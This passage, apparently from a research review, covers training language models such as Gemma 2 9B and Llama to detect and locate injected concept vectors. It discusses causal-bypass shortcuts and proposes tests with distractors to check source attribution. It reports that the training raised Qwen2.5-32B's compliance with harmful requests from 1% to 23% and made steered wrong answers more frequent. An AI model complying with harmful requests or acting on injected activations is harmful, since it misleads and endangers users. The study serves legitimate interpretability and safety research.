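Training seems to have redirected a process the models already had. In Gemma 2 9B, the changes that different concepts cause become more alike from layer to layer, until most point in a similar direction near the output. A similar transformation happens before training, but its result doesn't trigger a report. After training, the result for "anger" strongly favors "Yes" over "No".

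Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested Gemma 2 9B with text that conflicted with the injection. When they told the model they were injecting one concept but injected another, it named the injected one in 89% of trials. When the background text was about one concept and they injected another, its score fell to 70%. The model never reported the background topic as the injected thought, but it sometimes failed to detect the injection, such as when it answered "No anomalies detected" after reading about cats with "dog" injected.

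This is the closest these training studies come to testing source attribution. The result is encouraging but limited, because every trial contained an injection. Nobody showed the model the text about cats without an injection and asked whether it detected one.

The training had serious side effects. Afterward, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training at 90% strength recovered part of that loss without reducing detection.

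Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B toward a wrong answer to a factual question, it gave that answer in 14.1% of trials before the training and 39.6% after. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

### Training models to locate injections

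*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained small Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had received an injection. Averaged over all tested layers and injection strengths, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 9.6% to 60.6% (chance is 10%). The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8-billion-parameter model from 16.8% to 28.3%. Before training, both larger models already reached 100% at their best settings, so training mainly widened the range of settings that worked for them.

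The gains depended on which vectors the researchers injected during training and at which layers. When they always injected at layer 3, the smallest model reached only 28.2%. When they varied the layer but used random vectors instead of concept vectors, it reached 14.9%.

The paper also reports that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is weak evidence of a general skill because guessing gives 50%. At the model's best setting, though, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some transfer occurred. The 52.2% comes from a version also trained to name the concept, but the paper reports only how well that version judged location and strength.

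None of this trains detection or source attribution, because every trial contained an injected thought and the model's reply already began with a statement that it had detected one. The paper leaves open whether the skill would carry over to natural cases, such as a conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt.

### How training can teach a shortcut

Training can lead to causal bypassing, in which a report is accurate but doesn't depend on the state it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* warns that a model relying on memorized facts about itself may fail in situations that its training didn't cover. Injection training avoids the simplest form of bypassing, because the same text appears with and without an injection, so the model must use its activations to answer correctly. But the model may still learn to use a cue that merely accompanied injections during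 training.

Such cues are easy to find. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* trained a simple linear classifier to read the location of an injection from OLMo 3 32B's activations. After only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even in networks with random weights, a classifier did better than chance. Training a model to locate injections may therefore require little more than connecting these cues to its answers.

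Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained detectors whose success rate depended on the direction of the injected vector. They tested one detector on vectors from ten other extraction methods and compared these with the training vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It detected 91% of injections for a method with a similarity of 0.86, but 1% for one with 0.29. The detector had learned a family of directions and would miss injections from outside it.

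Their analysis of an ideal detector also shows how a shortcut could affect source attribution. If activations vary normally around an expected value, the best score for detecting a known vector v is

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ(x))

Here h′ is the activation that the detector receives, μ(x) is the activation expected from the prompt x alone, and Σ describes how activations usually vary. Subtracting μ(x) matters most for attribution because it removes the part of the activation that the text would have produced anyway.

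Suppose the activation's component along the sushi vector is 1 for a neutral prompt and 6 for a prompt about sushi, and an injection adds 5. An injection into the neutral prompt then gives 6, the same as the sushi prompt without an injection. The ideal detector subtracts the value expected for the prompt, which leaves 5 for the injection and 0 for the sushi prompt. A simpler detector that reports an injection whenever the component is above 3 would report one in both cases. If all the training prompts are neutral, the two detectors give the same answers during training, so training doesn't favor the better one.

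Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection*. According to the summary in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on information correlated with it, and training on interventions reduces this reliance. An intervention can change the signal without changing the correlated information, so a model that relies on that information gets the answer wrong. To train source attribution in the same way, researchers would need to vary the text and the injection independently.

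### A test that would expose the shortcut

Researchers could train a model on injections at some strengths and layers, using vectors from one extraction method, then test it on new strengths, layers and extraction methods. Poor results would show that the model had learned to detect injections only under the training conditions, while good results would show only that it detects injections in general. The test also needs distractors, trials in which the text strongly suggests a concept but nothing is injected.

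A simple score for attribution is

A = P("injected" | injection, neutral text) − P("injected" | suggestive text, no injection)

Suppose a model reports 95% of injections, raises no false alarms on neutral text, and reports an injection on 90% of distractors. The usual comparison with neutral text gives a difference of 95 percentage points, while A is only 5 points.

If the researchers also use distractors in training, the model may learn a new shortcut, such as answering "text" whenever the concept's name appears in the prompt. Two kinds of trial would reveal this shortcut. In one, the text suggests sushi without naming it, by describing vinegared rice and raw fish. In the other, the text names sushi and the researchers also inject the concept, so the model should report both sources.

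The studies of direct training ran only some of these tests. Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied the layer in Gemma 2 9B, and detection stayed above 85% from the midpoint of the network onward. But they retrained the model for at least some of the layers, so it isn't clear how well a detector trained at one layer works at another.

| Part of the test | Fonseca Rivera and Africa | *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* |
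|---|---|---|
| New concepts | Yes | Yes |
| New strengths | No | One, in the strength comparison |
| New layers | Unclear | Yes, after training at layer 3 only |
| New vector types | Yes | Yes, after training on random vectors |
| Text suggests one concept, injection of another | Yes, in Gemma 2 9B | No |
| Text suggests a concept, no injection | No | No |
| Text and injection of the same concept | No | No |
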